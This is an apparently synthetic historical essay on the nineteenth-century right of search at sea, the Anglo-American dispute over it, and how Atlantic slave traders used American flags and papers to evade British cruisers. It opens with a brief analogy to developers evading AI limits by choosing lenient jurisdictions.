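# The right of search, the American flag and the Atlantic slave trade, with the question it raises for limits on creating AI

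## Who may stop a ship on the open sea

The right of search is the power of a warship to stop a foreign merchant ship and examine its papers, hold and cargo. In the nineteenth century Britain wanted that power so that its navy could suppress the Atlantic slave trade, which Parliament had forbidden to British subjects in 1807. In peacetime a British captain could lawfully search a foreign ship only if that ship's government had agreed. Some governments refused, including the United States until 1862, and slave traders sailed under whichever flag protected them best. Limits on creating AI systems could be evaded in a similar way, since developers may be able to choose a country with lenient laws to govern their work.

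### Nationality at sea

A merchant ship has a nationality, much as a person does. It gets this from the state that registers it, which lawyers call the flag state. The captain proves the ship's nationality with its flag and, more convincingly, with its papers, which include the register, the crew list and other documents showing who owns the ship and where it is going. Nobody owns the open sea, so no government's law covers it in the way that French law covers France. A ship there is instead under the law of its flag state. A crime on board a French ship in mid-Atlantic is therefore a matter for French courts, even if another country's ship is nearby.

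Foreign warships have to leave such a ship alone. Judges reasoned that every state has an equal right to use the sea, so none has a right to police the others on it. In *The Antelope*, an 1825 slave-ship case in the U.S. Supreme Court, Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that "Russia and Geneva have equal rights," even though Geneva has no coast.

The main exception was war. A state at war could stop neutral merchant ships to check whether they were really enemy ships, were carrying war supplies to the enemy, or were running a blockade. Neutral governments complained about this belligerent right of search but accepted it as part of war. If the boarding officer found grounds for capture, he sent the ship to a prize court, which decided whether the capture was lawful. The other exception was piracy. Pirates robbed ships of every nation and acted for no state, so any state could seize them at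 any time.

Britain was at war with France for most of the years from 1793 to 1815. When Parliament banned the slave trade, the Royal Navy was already stopping neutral ships all over the Atlantic for reasons unrelated to slavery, a practice that ended with the war.

### The bans, and why they did not add up

Under the Act of 1807, British subjects could no longer buy, sell or carry slaves. Helfman explains in *The Court of Vice Admiralty at Sierra Leone* (2006) that they also could not fit out a ship for the purpose, and that the government could confiscate the ship and its gear if they did. Congress passed its own law in the same month, making it illegal to import slaves into the United States from 1 January 1808. Denmark had legislated in 1792. The Netherlands followed in 1814, and Spain undertook to make its trade illegal from May 1820, while Portugal gave up the trade only north of the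 equator.

In 1820 Congress declared slave trading by Americans to be piracy, punishable by death, though the United States hanged nobody for it until 1862. Any navy may seize a pirate who preys on all nations, but Congress could not put slave traders in that class by calling them pirates. Marshall explained why in 1825: the slave trade was not piracy under the general law of nations, so only a statute could make it so, and a statute binds no further than the power of the legislature that passed it. The Act of 1820 therefore let American courts hang American slave traders, but it gave American captains no authority over Spanish traders and gave British captains no authority at all.

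Each ban on the slave trade was a government's order to its own people. If every seafaring state had issued one, every slave trader in the Atlantic would have been a criminal at home, but each navy could still have arrested only its own country's traders. Marshall wrote, "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." An American slaver off the Congo was breaking American law, but there was nobody to arrest it unless an American warship was nearby. The United States sent its first patrol ship to West Africa in 1820 and kept no standing patrol there between 1824 and 1840.

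### Seizing without consent, 1808 to 1815

Britain at first ignored the difficulty. Its captains took captured slavers to the vice-admiralty court at Freetown, its West African naval base in the colony of Sierra Leone. Robert Thorpe, the chief judge from 1808, was a committed abolitionist who admitted he had no practice in admiralty law. According to Helfman's reconstruction from his letters, Thorpe held that Parliament's Act authoritatively declared the slave trade unlawful everywhere, so a British court could condemn (declare forfeit) any slave ship that a treaty with Britain did not expressly protect. In 1812 he complained that Americans swarmed on the coast and carried on the trade under Spanish or Portuguese flags. When he asked London how to treat such ships, Sir William Scott, the judge of the High Court of Admiralty, told him to obey Acts of Parliament, respect treaties and otherwise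 decide for himself.

The appeal courts in London had meanwhile taken a more careful line, which the U.S. Supreme Court later summarised. In the case of the *Amedie*, an American slave ship captured by the British, Sir William Grant said that an owner who asks a court to return his property must prove that he owns it, and that American law no longer allowed property of this kind. The owner therefore got nothing back, though Grant did not claim that Britain could enforce American law. In the case of the *Diana*, a Swedish slave ship, Scott returned the ship and cargo because Swedish law at the time permitted the trade. On this view, a flag state's ban on the trade helped a British captor because it removed the owner's claim.

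But Grant's argument assumed that the ship was properly before the court. Counsel for the United States in *The Antelope* pointed out that British captors had brought in the *Amedie* and similar ships either under the rights of war or on a lawful seizure for some other offence. The rights of war ended with the peace of 1815. Spain and Portugal were also protesting loudly, and Britain eventually paid Spain £400,000 and Portugal £300,000 for injuries to their subjects.

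### *Le Louis*

The test case was a French ship, *Le Louis*, which left Martinique in January 1816 for West Africa. On 11 March the British cutter *Queen Charlotte* caught it off Cape Mesurado, near present-day Monrovia, and the French crew fought. According to the British, the French killed eight of the cutter's men and wounded twelve; three Frenchmen died. The ship carried no captives, though two witnesses said it was about to load twelve. The court at Freetown condemned the ship, and its owners appealed to London.

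According to the report of *Le Louis*, a High Court of Admiralty case, the Crown's lawyers argued that France had already abolished the trade. They cited an article in the Anglo-French treaty of November 1815 and a declaration by the French minister Talleyrand, and added that the ship's master admitted he had heard of a prohibition. They also pointed to the large stores of water and beans, and to the irons, which the cargo list did not specify. They conceded that one country's courts do not punish breaches of another's domestic law, but said that slave trading broke a general law. More narrowly, they argued that British officers had good reason to look into the ship's nationality because it had recently been British and had both British and French colours on board.

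Stephen Lushington, for the owners, replied that the capture had happened as far outside British jurisdiction as the middle of the Baltic, and that it was the navy's men who had behaved like pirates. Scott, again the judge, found for the slave traders. Securing Europe's *The ‘melancholy transaction’. Judging slavery and piracy in 1817* gives Lushington's side of the hearing and describes Scott as an avowed abolitionist with a troubled conscience.

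Scott's judgment of 15 December 1817 starts from the equal right of all states to use the sea. A warship may search a foreign ship under the rights of war, but in peacetime only if the ship is a pirate. Scott held that slave traders were not pirates, because pirates have renounced every country and attack all of them indiscriminately, whereas slave traders did their business on particular coasts and alarmed nobody else at sea. He also could not say that the trade broke the law of nations. A judge finds that law in long practice, in treaties and in the formal acts of states, and states had practised and protected the trade for centuries. The only remaining basis for a search was consent, and France had refused to put a right of search into its treaty with Britain. The *Queen Charlotte* therefore had no right to stop the ship, and the crew's resistance did not justify taking it from its owners.

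The Crown had pressed Scott on what a court should do if the navy brought in a French ship full of captives. He said without hesitation that the court should give the ship back and leave the foreigner to the justice of his own country. When told that Britain's purpose was good, he replied that a nation "is not justified in assuming rights that do not belong to her" just because she means to use them well.

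Scott had a second ground for returning the ship, which leaves a little room for argument about how much he decided. He found no proof that France had outlawed the trade by the time of the capture, and on the older reasoning of the *Diana* that alone would have been enough. The U.S. Supreme Court noticed this but still read the judgment as going far to show that a British court must return a wrongly seized slaver even when the flag state had banned the trade. The British government also accepted this reading, and turned to making search treaties with one state after another.

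### *The Antelope*

*Le Louis* bound only British courts, and American judges disagreed about whether the slave trade violated the law of nations. In *United States v. The La Jeune Eugenie* (1822), the federal circuit court in Massachusetts disagreed with Scott and held that it did, although the court handed the ship over to the French government. The question reached the Supreme Court in 1825, in a case with complicated facts.

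In 1819 a privateer, a private warship licensed by a government to take enemy ships, secretly took on a crew in Baltimore and went raiding along the African coast. It seized twenty-five Africans from an American slaver out of Rhode Island and more from several Portuguese ships, and it captured a Spanish slaver, the *Antelope*, with the people on board. After the privateer was wrecked off Brazil, its remaining crew continued in the *Antelope* under an American captain. An American revenue cutter found the ship hovering off Florida with more than 280 Africans aboard and took it into Savannah. The vice-consuls of Spain and Portugal claimed the Africans as their countrymen's property, while the United States argued that they were free. About a third of the Africans died. Since nobody could tell who had come from which ship, the lower court ordered that sixteen people be chosen by lot to represent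 the survivors of the twenty-five taken from the American slaver.

Marshall accepted that the slave trade was contrary to the law of nature, because everyone has a right to the fruits of his own labour. But he said that a judge must go by the usage of nations, whatever a moralist might answer, and that usage had sanctioned the trade for nearly two centuries. He reasoned that a right all states hold by common consent can be lost only by consent, and that each state can give it up only for its own people. No navy could therefore bring in a foreign slaver in peacetime, "even where the vessel belongs to a nation which has prohibited the trade". Scott's judgment had left this partly to inference, but Marshall stated it outright, as a general rule for American warships. The case did not strictly require such a rule, since the *Antelope* had come into American hands from an American captain close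 to the American coast.

The justices were divided on whether to give the Spanish claimants the Africans taken with the *Antelope*, so the lower court's order in the claimants' favour stood. But the court required proof of the number of people claimed, and accepted only 93 of the 166 to whom two Spanish officers had sworn. It rejected the Portuguese claim. No Portuguese owner had come forward in five years, and Marshall concluded that the real owner belonged to some other nation and dared not show himself. He treated it as common knowledge that Americans and others who could not use their own flag carried on the trade under foreign ones. The court had witnesses and five years of evidence to help it judge whether a flag showed a ship's true ownership, while a naval officer off the coast of Africa had to decide in an afternoon.

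### Impressment

Americans also resented British searches because of impressment, the Royal Navy's practice of taking sailors by force to man its warships. During the French wars, British captains impressed men from American merchant ships. An officer who boarded under the belligerent right of search could muster the crew and take any man he judged to be a British subject. Britain did not accept that a man born British could become American by naturalisation, so it took some sailors whom Americans considered American citizens. In 1807 a British warship even fired on an American warship, the *Chesapeake*, and took four men from it.

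Carlisle's *The Right of Search Controversies, 1839-1842 and 1857-1858* describes impressment as a crucial cause of the United States' declaration of war on Britain in 1812. Support for the war was strongest in the west, far from any harbour, and weakest in seafaring New England, which suggests that injured national pride mattered as much as the danger to sailors. In the peace treaty, Britain did not promise to stop searching American ships in peacetime. The British thought such a promise redundant because their own law did not allow these searches without a treaty, and the ruling in *Le Louis* soon confirmed this.

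To an American crew, however, an anti-slavery boarding looked just like the earlier boardings for impressment. An armed officer climbed aboard, asked for the papers, read the crew list and looked at the men. According to Carlisle, American officials and newspaper editors were saying openly around 1840 that Britain would use such boardings to impress naturalised Americans, obstruct honest American trade with Africa and insult the flag. The fear of impressment was out of date, since the navy's need for men had ended with the French wars. But Britain had never signed a treaty giving up its claim to impress sailors, and an American politician who distrusted British officers could cite events within living memory.

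### A suspected slaver under a foreign flag

Suppose a British officer off West Africa, in peacetime after 1817, sights a ship he believes is a slaver. It flies the flag of a state that has not signed a search treaty with Britain.

He may:

- sail close, look the ship over, hail the master with questions and follow it;
- go on board if the master lets him;
- stop and seize it if it is in truth a British ship, or a pirate in the ordinary sense, whatever flag it flies, though he acts at his own risk and may owe damages if he has guessed wrong;
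- report it to the flag state's government, or to one of its warships if he can find one.

He may not:

- force the ship to stop, or board it against the master's will, in order to look for slaves;
- seize it, even if he can see captives on the deck and even if the flag state has banned the trade;
- treat the crew as pirates because they resist him;
- take it to Freetown and expect the court to keep it, since on Scott's ruling the owner would get it back.

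If the flag state has signed a search treaty, the officer may do whatever that treaty allows. Otherwise his authority depends almost entirely on whether the flag is genuine, and he cannot find that out without boarding, because the papers are in the master's cabin. A British slaver that hoists American colours is still British and open to seizure, but if the ship turns out to be American, he had no right to board it. To deal with this problem, Britain eventually claimed a narrower right of visit, limited to checking the flag. The United States denied that any such right existed.

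## Obtaining a foreign government's consent to search

*Le Louis* confirmed that Britain needed the consent of every government whose ships it wanted to search. Britain had already signed treaties with Portugal and Spain earlier in 1817, and it also tried to persuade several governments at once. Du Bois's *The Suppression of the African Slave Trade* (1896) describes a conference in 1818 at which Britain unsuccessfully asked the European powers for a limited right to search one another's ships. At the Congress of Verona in 1822, British delegates reported that in seven months of the previous year 352 ships had entered African ports north of the equator and traders had carried off 21,000 people, even though all but one country in Europe and America had laws against the trade. They asked the powers to declare the trade piracy, to deny their flags to foreigners who used them for slaving, and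 to ban the produce of colonies whose governments allowed the trade. The powers agreed only to condemn the trade again in general terms.

General promises had proved useless. In 1814 Denmark promised Britain to forbid its subjects the slave trade, and the United States promised in the Treaty of Ghent to use its best endeavours against it. According to Hansard, the record of Parliament, a speaker in an 1845 Commons debate pointed out that neither treaty contained any means of enforcement. Britain therefore kept negotiating for a right of search with one government at a time.

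### Paying for Spain's agreement

Portugal conceded the right of search first, in July 1817, and Spain followed on 23 September. Lord Castlereagh, the foreign secretary, defended the Spanish treaty in the Commons the next February. According to his speech in Hansard, Britain had once offered Spain £850,000 and a loan of ten million dollars to abolish the trade immediately, and Spain had refused. Spain now accepted £400,000 and in return banned the trade north of the equator at once and everywhere from May 1820. The money covered past captures and the losses abolition would cause. Castlereagh said merchants in Havana had offered five times as much for permission to continue the trade. He was asking Parliament to pay, so he had a reason to make the price look low.

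### What a treaty had to settle

Under the *Treaty between his Britannic Majesty and his Catholic Majesty*, printed in Hansard, only warships of the two royal navies could search, and only if they carried the special instructions annexed to the treaty. A lieutenant or more senior officer had to lead the search and conduct it "in the most mild manner".

France had refused any such arrangement after 1815, but the government that came to power in the revolution of 1830 signed one in November 1831. The *Convention between His Majesty and the King of the French* placed tighter limits on British captains. Each cruiser needed authorization from both governments. The two governments fixed the number of cruisers every year, and neither could have more than twice as many as the other, so the number France commissioned limited the number Britain could.

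The treaties also covered different waters. The Spanish treaty protected ships south of the equator while Spain still allowed the slave trade there, unless the chase had begun north of it. On that wording the protection should have ended in 1820, though the 1845 speaker remembered the treaty as giving no power to search in the south. Under the French convention, British warships could search French ships only in certain zones. One ran along West Africa from fifteen degrees north to ten degrees south, and others extended twenty leagues (about sixty nautical miles) from Madagascar, Cuba, Puerto Rico and Brazil. A cruiser could follow a ship out of the coastal belts if it never lost sight of her.

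To search a Spanish ship, an officer needed reasonable grounds to suspect that it carried captives from the illegal trade. He could detain it only if he found captives aboard. The Anglo-Dutch *Treaty concerning the slave trade* of 1818 also required reasonable grounds. Castlereagh told MPs he would have liked wider grounds for detention, but had kept them narrow to avoid disputes and make it easier for other governments to join. The narrow grounds for detention later became the treaty's worst weakness.

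He also had to find a court, because no independent state, he said, would let a foreign court confiscate its subjects' property in peacetime, and Britain did not trust the courts of the owner's country to do it. The answer was a mixed commission court, to which each of the two states appointed a judge and an arbitrator. If the judges disagreed, they chose one of the arbitrators by lot, and his vote settled the case without appeal. The court could confiscate the ship and cargo and free the captives, but the treaty gave it no power to punish the crew. Martinez, in *Antislavery Courts and the Dawn of International Human Rights Law* (2008), counts more than 600 cases in courts of this kind and almost 80,000 people freed.

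The Anglo-French arrangement instead used national courts, where judges applied only their own country's law. A British captor handed a French ship to French authorities at Gorée, Martinique, Bourbon or Cayenne, depending on where he had caught it, and a French captor handed a British ship to British authorities.

Finally, the Spanish treaty made the captor liable for wrongful detention, and his government had to pay within a year if he did not. For a ship of 120 tons, the captor owed £5 for each day of delay, plus a shilling a day to feed each captive. Spanish rules allowed a ship of that size 300 captives, so detaining a full one could cost him £20 a day before any other losses. If the ship was a total loss, the owner could also claim the captives' value at their destination, with a deduction for the usual number of deaths on the voyage. An officer therefore took a considerable risk whenever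 he detained a Spanish ship on doubtful evidence.

The main agreements up to 1840 were these:

| Signed | With | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July 1817 | Portugal | Search north of the equator; captives must be aboard; mixed courts |
| 23 September 1817 | Spain | Captives must be aboard; mixed courts; full Spanish ban from May 1820 |
| 4 May 1818 | Netherlands | Mixed courts; equipment clause added in January 1823 |
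| 6 November 1824 | Sweden | Mutual search |
| 23 November 1826 | Brazil | Imports of captives illegal after three years; mixed courts |
| 30 November 1831, 22 March 1833 | France | Search in named zones; national courts; equipment clause from 1833 |
| July and August 1834 | Denmark, Sardinia | Terms similar to the French; national courts |
| 28 June 1835 | Spain | Equipment clause; wider search area; condemned ships broken up |
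| 1837–1838 | Hanse towns, Tuscany, Two Sicilies | Mutual search; national courts |
| 1839–1840 | Chile, Venezuela, Argentina, Uruguay, Haiti, Bolivia, Texas | Mutual search; mixed courts for some, national courts for others |

### The equipment clause

A ship bound for Africa to load several hundred people looked different from one going to buy palm oil. It needed somewhere to put them, something to restrain them with, and food and water for weeks at sea. The Crown's lawyers had pointed to the water, beans and irons aboard *Le Louis*, but under the early search treaties such things did not justify detention. The equipment clause made them evidence. The supplementary *Convention between His Majesty and the King of the French* of 1833 listed:

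- hatches with open gratings, where merchant ships usually had solid covers;
- more partitions in the hold or on deck than a trading ship needed;
- spare planks for laying a second deck, known as a slave deck;
- shackles, bolts or handcuffs;
- more drinking water than the crew needed;
- an unreasonable number of water casks, unless the master had a customs certificate stating that the owner had given security to use them for palm oil or another lawful trade;
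- more mess tubs, from which the crew ate, than the crew needed;
- two or more copper boilers, or one that was plainly too large;
- rice, manioc flour or maize beyond the crew's needs and missing from the cargo list.

The list hardly changed from treaty to treaty. Britain's 1841 treaty with Ecuador, reprinted in *Legislation on the slave trade*, adds surplus matting.

Any one of these items was enough for the court to presume that the ship was a slaver, and the owner then had to prove otherwise. Under the French convention, he received no compensation even if the court released the ship, so the clause also removed much of the captor's financial risk. The rule was hard on honest merchants, since several items had innocent uses and officers could disagree about how much water a crew needed. The customs certificate was a concession to palm-oil traders, who carried large numbers of casks.

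Spain resisted the clause for years. In 1822 it accepted that a court could condemn a ship that had carried captives earlier on the same voyage, even if they were no longer aboard. According to *The treaty of 1835* (2009), a chapter on the later negotiations, the foreign secretary George Canning responded to a Spanish royal order of 1826 by proposing that Spain copy the Dutch equipment article. Spain did not agree until June 1835.

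Until then, a British officer could seize a Spanish slaver only if captives were aboard. The ship could leave Havana with its shackles and planking, anchor off the African coast and wait. If an officer searched it there and found the equipment but no captives, he had to let it go. He had to catch it after loading, when the captives were already below deck and the crew was trying hardest to escape. Some crews hurried the captives ashore when they saw a cruiser, and some threw them into the sea.

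After 1835 the officer could seize the ship on its outward voyage, before it had loaded anyone. According to Hansard, Lord Glenelg pointed to two other improvements when he presented the treaty to the House of Lords in 1836. The treaty widened the search area along the African coast, and it required the authorities to break up condemned ships, which they had previously sold, often to buyers who sent them back to slaving. Spanish traders responded by switching to the Portuguese flag. In 1839 Parliament authorised British courts to condemn Portuguese ships on the same sort of evidence, and the American flag then became much more valuable to slavers.

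### Adams and the foreign judges

Britain had been asking the United States for consent since 20 June 1818, when Castlereagh suggested a mutual and strictly limited right of search to Richard Rush, the American minister in London. His government instructed Rush to reply that it wanted to suppress the trade but that the proposal did not suit American institutions. Congress was less certain. According to Du Bois, the House of Representatives adopted committee reports on the subject in 1820 and 1821, including one that recommended granting a right of search, but the reports failed in the Senate.

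In December 1820 the new British minister in Washington, Stratford Canning, put the case to John Quincy Adams, the secretary of state. Adams replied on 30 December that foreign officers would be searching American ships for offences against American law, and could take them to a foreign port. There, a court with at least half its members foreign would decide the case. The Supreme Court could not correct its decision, and Congress could not impeach its judges for misconduct. Adams held that the Constitution gave the federal government no power to subject citizens' persons, property and reputations to such officers and courts, however good the purpose.

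This was a fair description of the treaties Britain was then signing. Under a treaty like Spain's, a British judge and a British arbitrator chosen by lot could outvote an American judge who wanted to release an American ship. But the argument was mainly against the courts, and a treaty that sent every captured ship home for trial would have answered most of it. Adams also objected to search itself. *Chained to History*, a study of slavery in American foreign relations, quotes his warning to Canning that searching in peacetime could lead to other changes and eventually to "the dominion of the Sea". Adams suggested that the two navies cooperate off Africa instead, and Britain accepted.

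### The convention of 1824

The next attempt dealt with search through the law of piracy. In February 1823 the House voted down an amendment that accepted a qualified right of search, then asked the president to negotiate with the European maritime powers to have the slave trade denounced as piracy. Adams took the idea to Canning, who replied that two national statutes would not be enough. He said the trade had to be piracy under the law of nations, and that enforcing this would involve a right of search.

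Adams agreed, and found a way around his own objection. His draft treaty let any nation's officers seize a slave ship, but only the courts of the ship's own country could try it. Although a statute could not make slave trading piracy for other nations, a treaty could do so among the states that signed it.

Rush presented the draft in London in January 1824. Britain accepted the American conditions that it declare the slave trade piracy in its own law, hold captors strictly responsible for their conduct, and exempt merchant ships escorted by their own navy. Parliament passed the piracy law that year. Britain also asked that citizens of either country caught under a third country's flag be sent home for trial, and that the treaty apply to citizens who chartered a third country's ship. Without these additions, an American trader could have escaped the treaty by hiring a foreign ship.

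President Monroe sent the convention to the Senate on 30 April. On 21 May he sent a special message explaining why he had signed it and predicting that it would begin a system that could end the trade. The Senate amended the convention the same day, after an attack led, according to Du Bois, by Senator Johnson of Louisiana. The amendments allowed either party to withdraw at six months' notice and excluded American waters from the right of search. The Senate nearly excluded West Indian waters too. It also struck out the clause on chartered ships, which Du Bois thought had perhaps threatened American slave-trading interests most.

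Britain refused to sign a convention that excluded American waters. As amended, the convention would have let a slave ship escape British search as it approached the United States to land captives, and an American could still have hired a foreign ship for the voyage. Du Bois also blames the timing, since 1824 was a presidential election year and Adams was a candidate. Whatever individual senators' motives were, the draft had already dealt with the issue of trial by foreign judges.

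### The refusals of 1833 and 1834

The Anglo-French convention of 1831 committed both governments to invite other maritime states to join. In August 1833 the British minister in Washington, Charles Vaughan, invited the United States. Louis McLane, President Jackson's secretary of state, said he would have to sound out Congress. In December Vaughan and his French colleague pressed for an answer. McLane replied that the president thought the conventions open to the same objections that earlier governments had been unable to overcome. Even without those objections, Jackson would have refused because the proposal extended search to the American coast.

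Lord Palmerston, now the British foreign secretary, offered to exclude the American coast from the search area. *Chained to History* recounts that he thought cruisers off Africa and in the West Indies would be enough, because slavers would have to cross thousands of miles of sea "unprotected by any Flag". Du Bois describes the new offer differently, as the 1824 convention with the Senate's amendments. In both accounts, Britain conceded the point over which it had let that convention fail.

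McLane's successor, John Forsyth of Georgia, refused on 4 October 1834. He wrote that the United States had no territory outside the American continent, so a ship captured off Africa would have to cross the ocean for trial. Its owner might receive compensation if the court cleared him, but the delay could ruin his business. Forsyth did not want to discuss the matter further, and said the United States would not join any convention on the slave trade.

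Forsyth's objection to sending Americans home for trial had a practical basis, because France could try its ships at Gorée and the United States had nowhere comparable. But Adams had objected to trying Americans abroad, and together the two objections left almost nowhere to try a captured American ship.

### The stated reasons and the private one

McLane had privately given Vaughan, the British minister, another reason, which was that he feared inflaming the southern states. He said that efforts to found antislavery societies had made slaveholders throughout the country suspicious of any federal action touching the slave trade, even though joining the conventions would not affect slavery in the states. Vaughan warned him that deferring to slaveholders would damage the country's reputation in Europe. That December, Vaughan told Palmerston that the administration was holding back because of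 "an apprehension of alarming the Southern States".

Both statements appear to come from Vaughan, who had a failed negotiation to explain. McLane may also have found it convenient to blame other people's feelings. Still, the timing supports McLane. In 1824, only nine years after the war with Britain ended, Monroe's government signed a convention allowing British officers to seize American slave ships. If memories of boarding and impressment had been the main obstacle, resistance should have been strongest then. Ten years later, Britain offered national courts and no search off the American coast, yet the American refusal was firmer.

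Southern alarm had grown in the meantime. Nat Turner led a slave revolt in Virginia in 1831, antislavery societies were forming in the United States, and Parliament voted in 1833 to abolish slavery in most British colonies. *Chained to History* describes southerners who saw British attacks on the slave trade as a step towards abolishing slavery itself.

None of this makes the sovereignty argument a pretence. Adams was a New Englander who later fought the slaveholders in Congress, and his fear of British power at sea was reasonable. Du Bois, who had no sympathy for American slave traders, accepts that a right of search would virtually have made Britain the policeman of the seas. He also suspects that the American government disliked having foreigners expose its failure to enforce its own laws. But France shared the worry about British power and dealt with it by limiting the number of cruisers.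 Forsyth did not ask for a tighter limit. The Constitution was not an absolute barrier to mixed courts either, since the United States accepted them in 1862, after most of the slave states had left the Union.

Sovereignty explains much of Adams's position in 1820. There is less evidence of motive for 1824, although the Senate's changes plainly helped slave traders. By 1833 the fear of slaveholders looks like the stronger reason, because McLane acknowledged that the conventions would not affect American slavery and still did not want to raise the subject.

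## How slavers obtained and used the American flag

A slave trader in Havana of any nationality could use the American flag, provided he had an American-built ship, American papers and an American captain. He could then send a fully equipped slaver to Africa, and no British officer had the right to search it on the way. Once the ship was ready to load captives, he usually changed its flag, papers and captain for the voyage home.

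### A voyage from Havana

The United States gave a register only to ships that its citizens owned. The owner swore to his ownership before a customs officer and gave a bond, a sum he would forfeit if anyone misused the register. A foreign slave trader therefore had to control the ship without appearing to own it. Traders in Havana did this in several ways:

- The American captain transferred the ship on paper to his mate, who took it to Africa under its old colours.
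- The trader agreed to buy the ship on delivery in Africa, paying half the price at Havana and half on arrival. Until then it really did belong to the American seller.
- An agent bought the ship in the name of an American who lived elsewhere.
- The trader chartered the ship for a long period instead of buying it.

In *Seizure of American Vessels* (1841), President John Tyler sent Congress despatches from Nicholas Trist, the American consul at Havana, including the papers for a ship sold through agents. The *John H. Holland*, a 73-ton schooner from Key West, was sold at Havana on 24 July 1838 for $3,000. Ignacio Badia signed for the seller, and Francisco Alvarez acted for the buyer, John F. Ohl of Philadelphia. When one American sold a ship to another abroad, the consul normally sent the register to Washington. The bill of sale, which copied the register word for word, then served as the ship's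 American papers until the ship returned to the United States, so a slaver that never went back could keep using the bill.

The trader also needed an American to act as master. The British judges at Freetown called such men "captains of the flag". The captain took an oath before the consul, who also certified the crew list, and the ship sailed for Africa with trade goods. If a British officer came aboard there, the captain showed him the papers.

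Slavers usually gave up the American flag just before loading captives. Once captives were aboard, an American captain risked hanging under the Act of 1820, and an American warship could seize his ship. A Portuguese or Spanish captain therefore took over, using papers the owner had obtained in advance. The American was then listed as a passenger, though he sometimes still gave the orders. Some crews cut the American register in half and sent the pieces home by separate ships. After the change of flag, the slaver relied on speed, because a British cruiser could seize a Portuguese or Spanish ship with captives aboard.

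The *Venus* completed this circuit in about four months. It reached Havana from Baltimore on 4 August 1838 and soon left for Africa under American colours. British officers boarded it on the African coast but let it go because it was American. A cruiser later chased it, but the *Venus* outran it. In January 1839 it returned to Cuba as the Portuguese *Duquesa de Braganza*, after landing about 860 people. Trist found no sign that any American had a share in the voyage, and believed the ship had been built for a man in Havana. He suspected that the American captain had left the register on board for use on the way home. He thought the owners would happily have forfeited the $2,000 bond for that protection.

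Some ships had papers for two nationalities at once. The schooner *Washington*, also of Baltimore, sailed to the Cape Verde Islands, where its agents bought Portuguese papers. When it returned to Havana, the owner still had the American register and crew list, which Trist made him hand over. The owner also had an unused power of attorney from the American who had arranged the voyage. Trist pointed out that this document could support a claim either that the schooner was still American or that it had become Portuguese.

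### Real owners, borrowed names and false colours

A British officer could meet any of these ships under the American flag:

| Owner | Papers | What the officer could do |
|---|---|---|
| American | Genuine and true | Nothing, even if captives were aboard |
| Foreign, behind an American name | Genuine documents resting on a false oath or sham sale | Seize it if a treaty covered the real owner's country, but only if he could prove who that owner was |
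| Foreign, with no American title at all | Forged, out of date or missing | Seize it on the same condition, at his own risk if he was wrong |

The practice in the middle row caused the most trouble, because the deception was in a private bargain on shore and the ship's papers could be in perfect order. Such bargains also make American involvement hard to measure. Marques (2013), in *The United States and the Transatlantic Slave Trade to the Americas, 1776-1867*, finds that Americans in the later trade supplied flags, papers and captains mostly as employees of Portuguese, Brazilian and Spanish traders. A few had a share in the voyages.

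Her Majesty's Commissioners' *Report of Mixed Courts at Sierra Leone for 1839* lists eleven ships that the judges at Freetown refused to try that year because they sailed under the American flag and pass. The judges believed that Cubans owned all eleven and that the ships were working for the Spanish trade or for a mixed trade to Cuba and Brazil. Six had obtained their registers at Baltimore. Two of the eleven, the *Mary Ann Cassard* and the *Mary Cushing*, came back to the court later that year as the *Violante* and the *Sete de Avril*. They had kept their American papers until they took captives aboard, and this time the judges condemned them.

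Another of the eleven was the *Iago*, of New Orleans, which a British lieutenant seized off West Africa in February 1839. Its captain said he was buying palm oil and money had disappeared from his trunk while he was ashore. Two years later Andrew Stevenson, the American minister in London, demanded redress, telling the British government that the ship was undoubtedly American. The judges had reported that its owner lived at Matanzas in Cuba. American papers thus gave a foreign slave trader the help of American diplomats as well as protection from search.

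But a false owner could cheat the real one. The American captains of the *Florida* and the *Perry Spencer*, both among the eleven, broke up their ships at Freetown, sold the pieces and kept the money. The men who had hired them could hardly sue, because they would have had to admit the American papers were a sham.

According to the British and Spanish Mixed Court of Justice's *Mixed Court report on seized 'Eliza Davidson'*, from April 1840, the brig's registered owners lived in Baltimore but had chartered it to Simon de Teran of Havana for two years. Teran was a partner in Pedro Martinez and Company, one of the city's leading slave-trading firms. He paid $8,500 in advance and agreed to pay for the crew, food, port charges and repairs. The contract allowed only trade that was lawful under the American flag, with a $5,000 penalty for breaking it. If the captain died, another American had to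 replace him.

British cruisers visited the *Eliza Davidson* three times on the African coast before Commander Joseph Denman detained it on 4 April. The brig carried two captive boys, Enjahe and Wurrah, and many more water casks than a lawful voyage needed. The captain claimed the boys were learning English and how to wait at table, but the steward had heard him say he would take them home to his children if no warship troubled him. Enjahe told the court that he came from a slave factory (a trading station that held captives for sale) and that the other captives there were to follow once the brig had collected rice for them.

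The court treated the charter as a disguised sale. Witnesses said a ship of that size would have been worth little more than half of $8,500 at seven or eight years old, and this one was about twelve. The captain, who had an interest in defending the charter, valued it at $12,000. The court also argued that, regardless of the price, the ship was Spanish for the two years of the charter because Teran had all the powers and duties of an owner during that time, even if he really meant to return it. The judges condemned the brig and freed the boys. Lord Palmerston's legal adviser approved the decision in September. American papers no longer gave complete protection if other papers on board showed that a Spaniard controlled the ship.

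### The complaints against Trist

Consuls were supposed to stop this kind of fraud, but they also earned fees by certifying ships' papers. Trist's name was on the papers of the *John H. Holland* and the *Eliza Davidson*. For a time he also stood in as Portuguese consul, so ships switching between the American and Portuguese flags could get both sets of papers through him.

The British commissioners in Havana complained that Trist would not act against slavers using his country's flag. When the *Venus* was about to return, they asked him to have its crew punished. He demanded their evidence, and they told him to examine the logbook and the crew himself. The British government then published a more serious charge, that he had signed blank forms for slave-ship captains to fill in as they liked.

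American captains had separate complaints about Trist, many of them about the treatment of masters and crews. In August 1839 shipmasters and shipowners meeting in New York demanded his immediate recall, and he answered them in a 35-page pamphlet, *Reply of N.P. Trist, consul at Havana* (1840). Another complaint, the House Committee on Commerce's *Memorial of G. F. Russell, and others*, reached Congress in 1840. The U.S. Congress' *Presidential message communicating copies of correspondence* contains 231 pages on the charge that he had wrongly granted papers to slavers.

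Trist called the story about blank forms a calumny and challenged Palmerston to produce the forms. He did not deny certifying the papers of ships that later carried slaves. He argued that a consul had no authority to investigate rumours about how an owner meant to use his ship, and that such authority would make the consul more powerful than any judge at home. He also accused the British commissioners of keeping the slave trade alive because their salaries and pensions depended on it.

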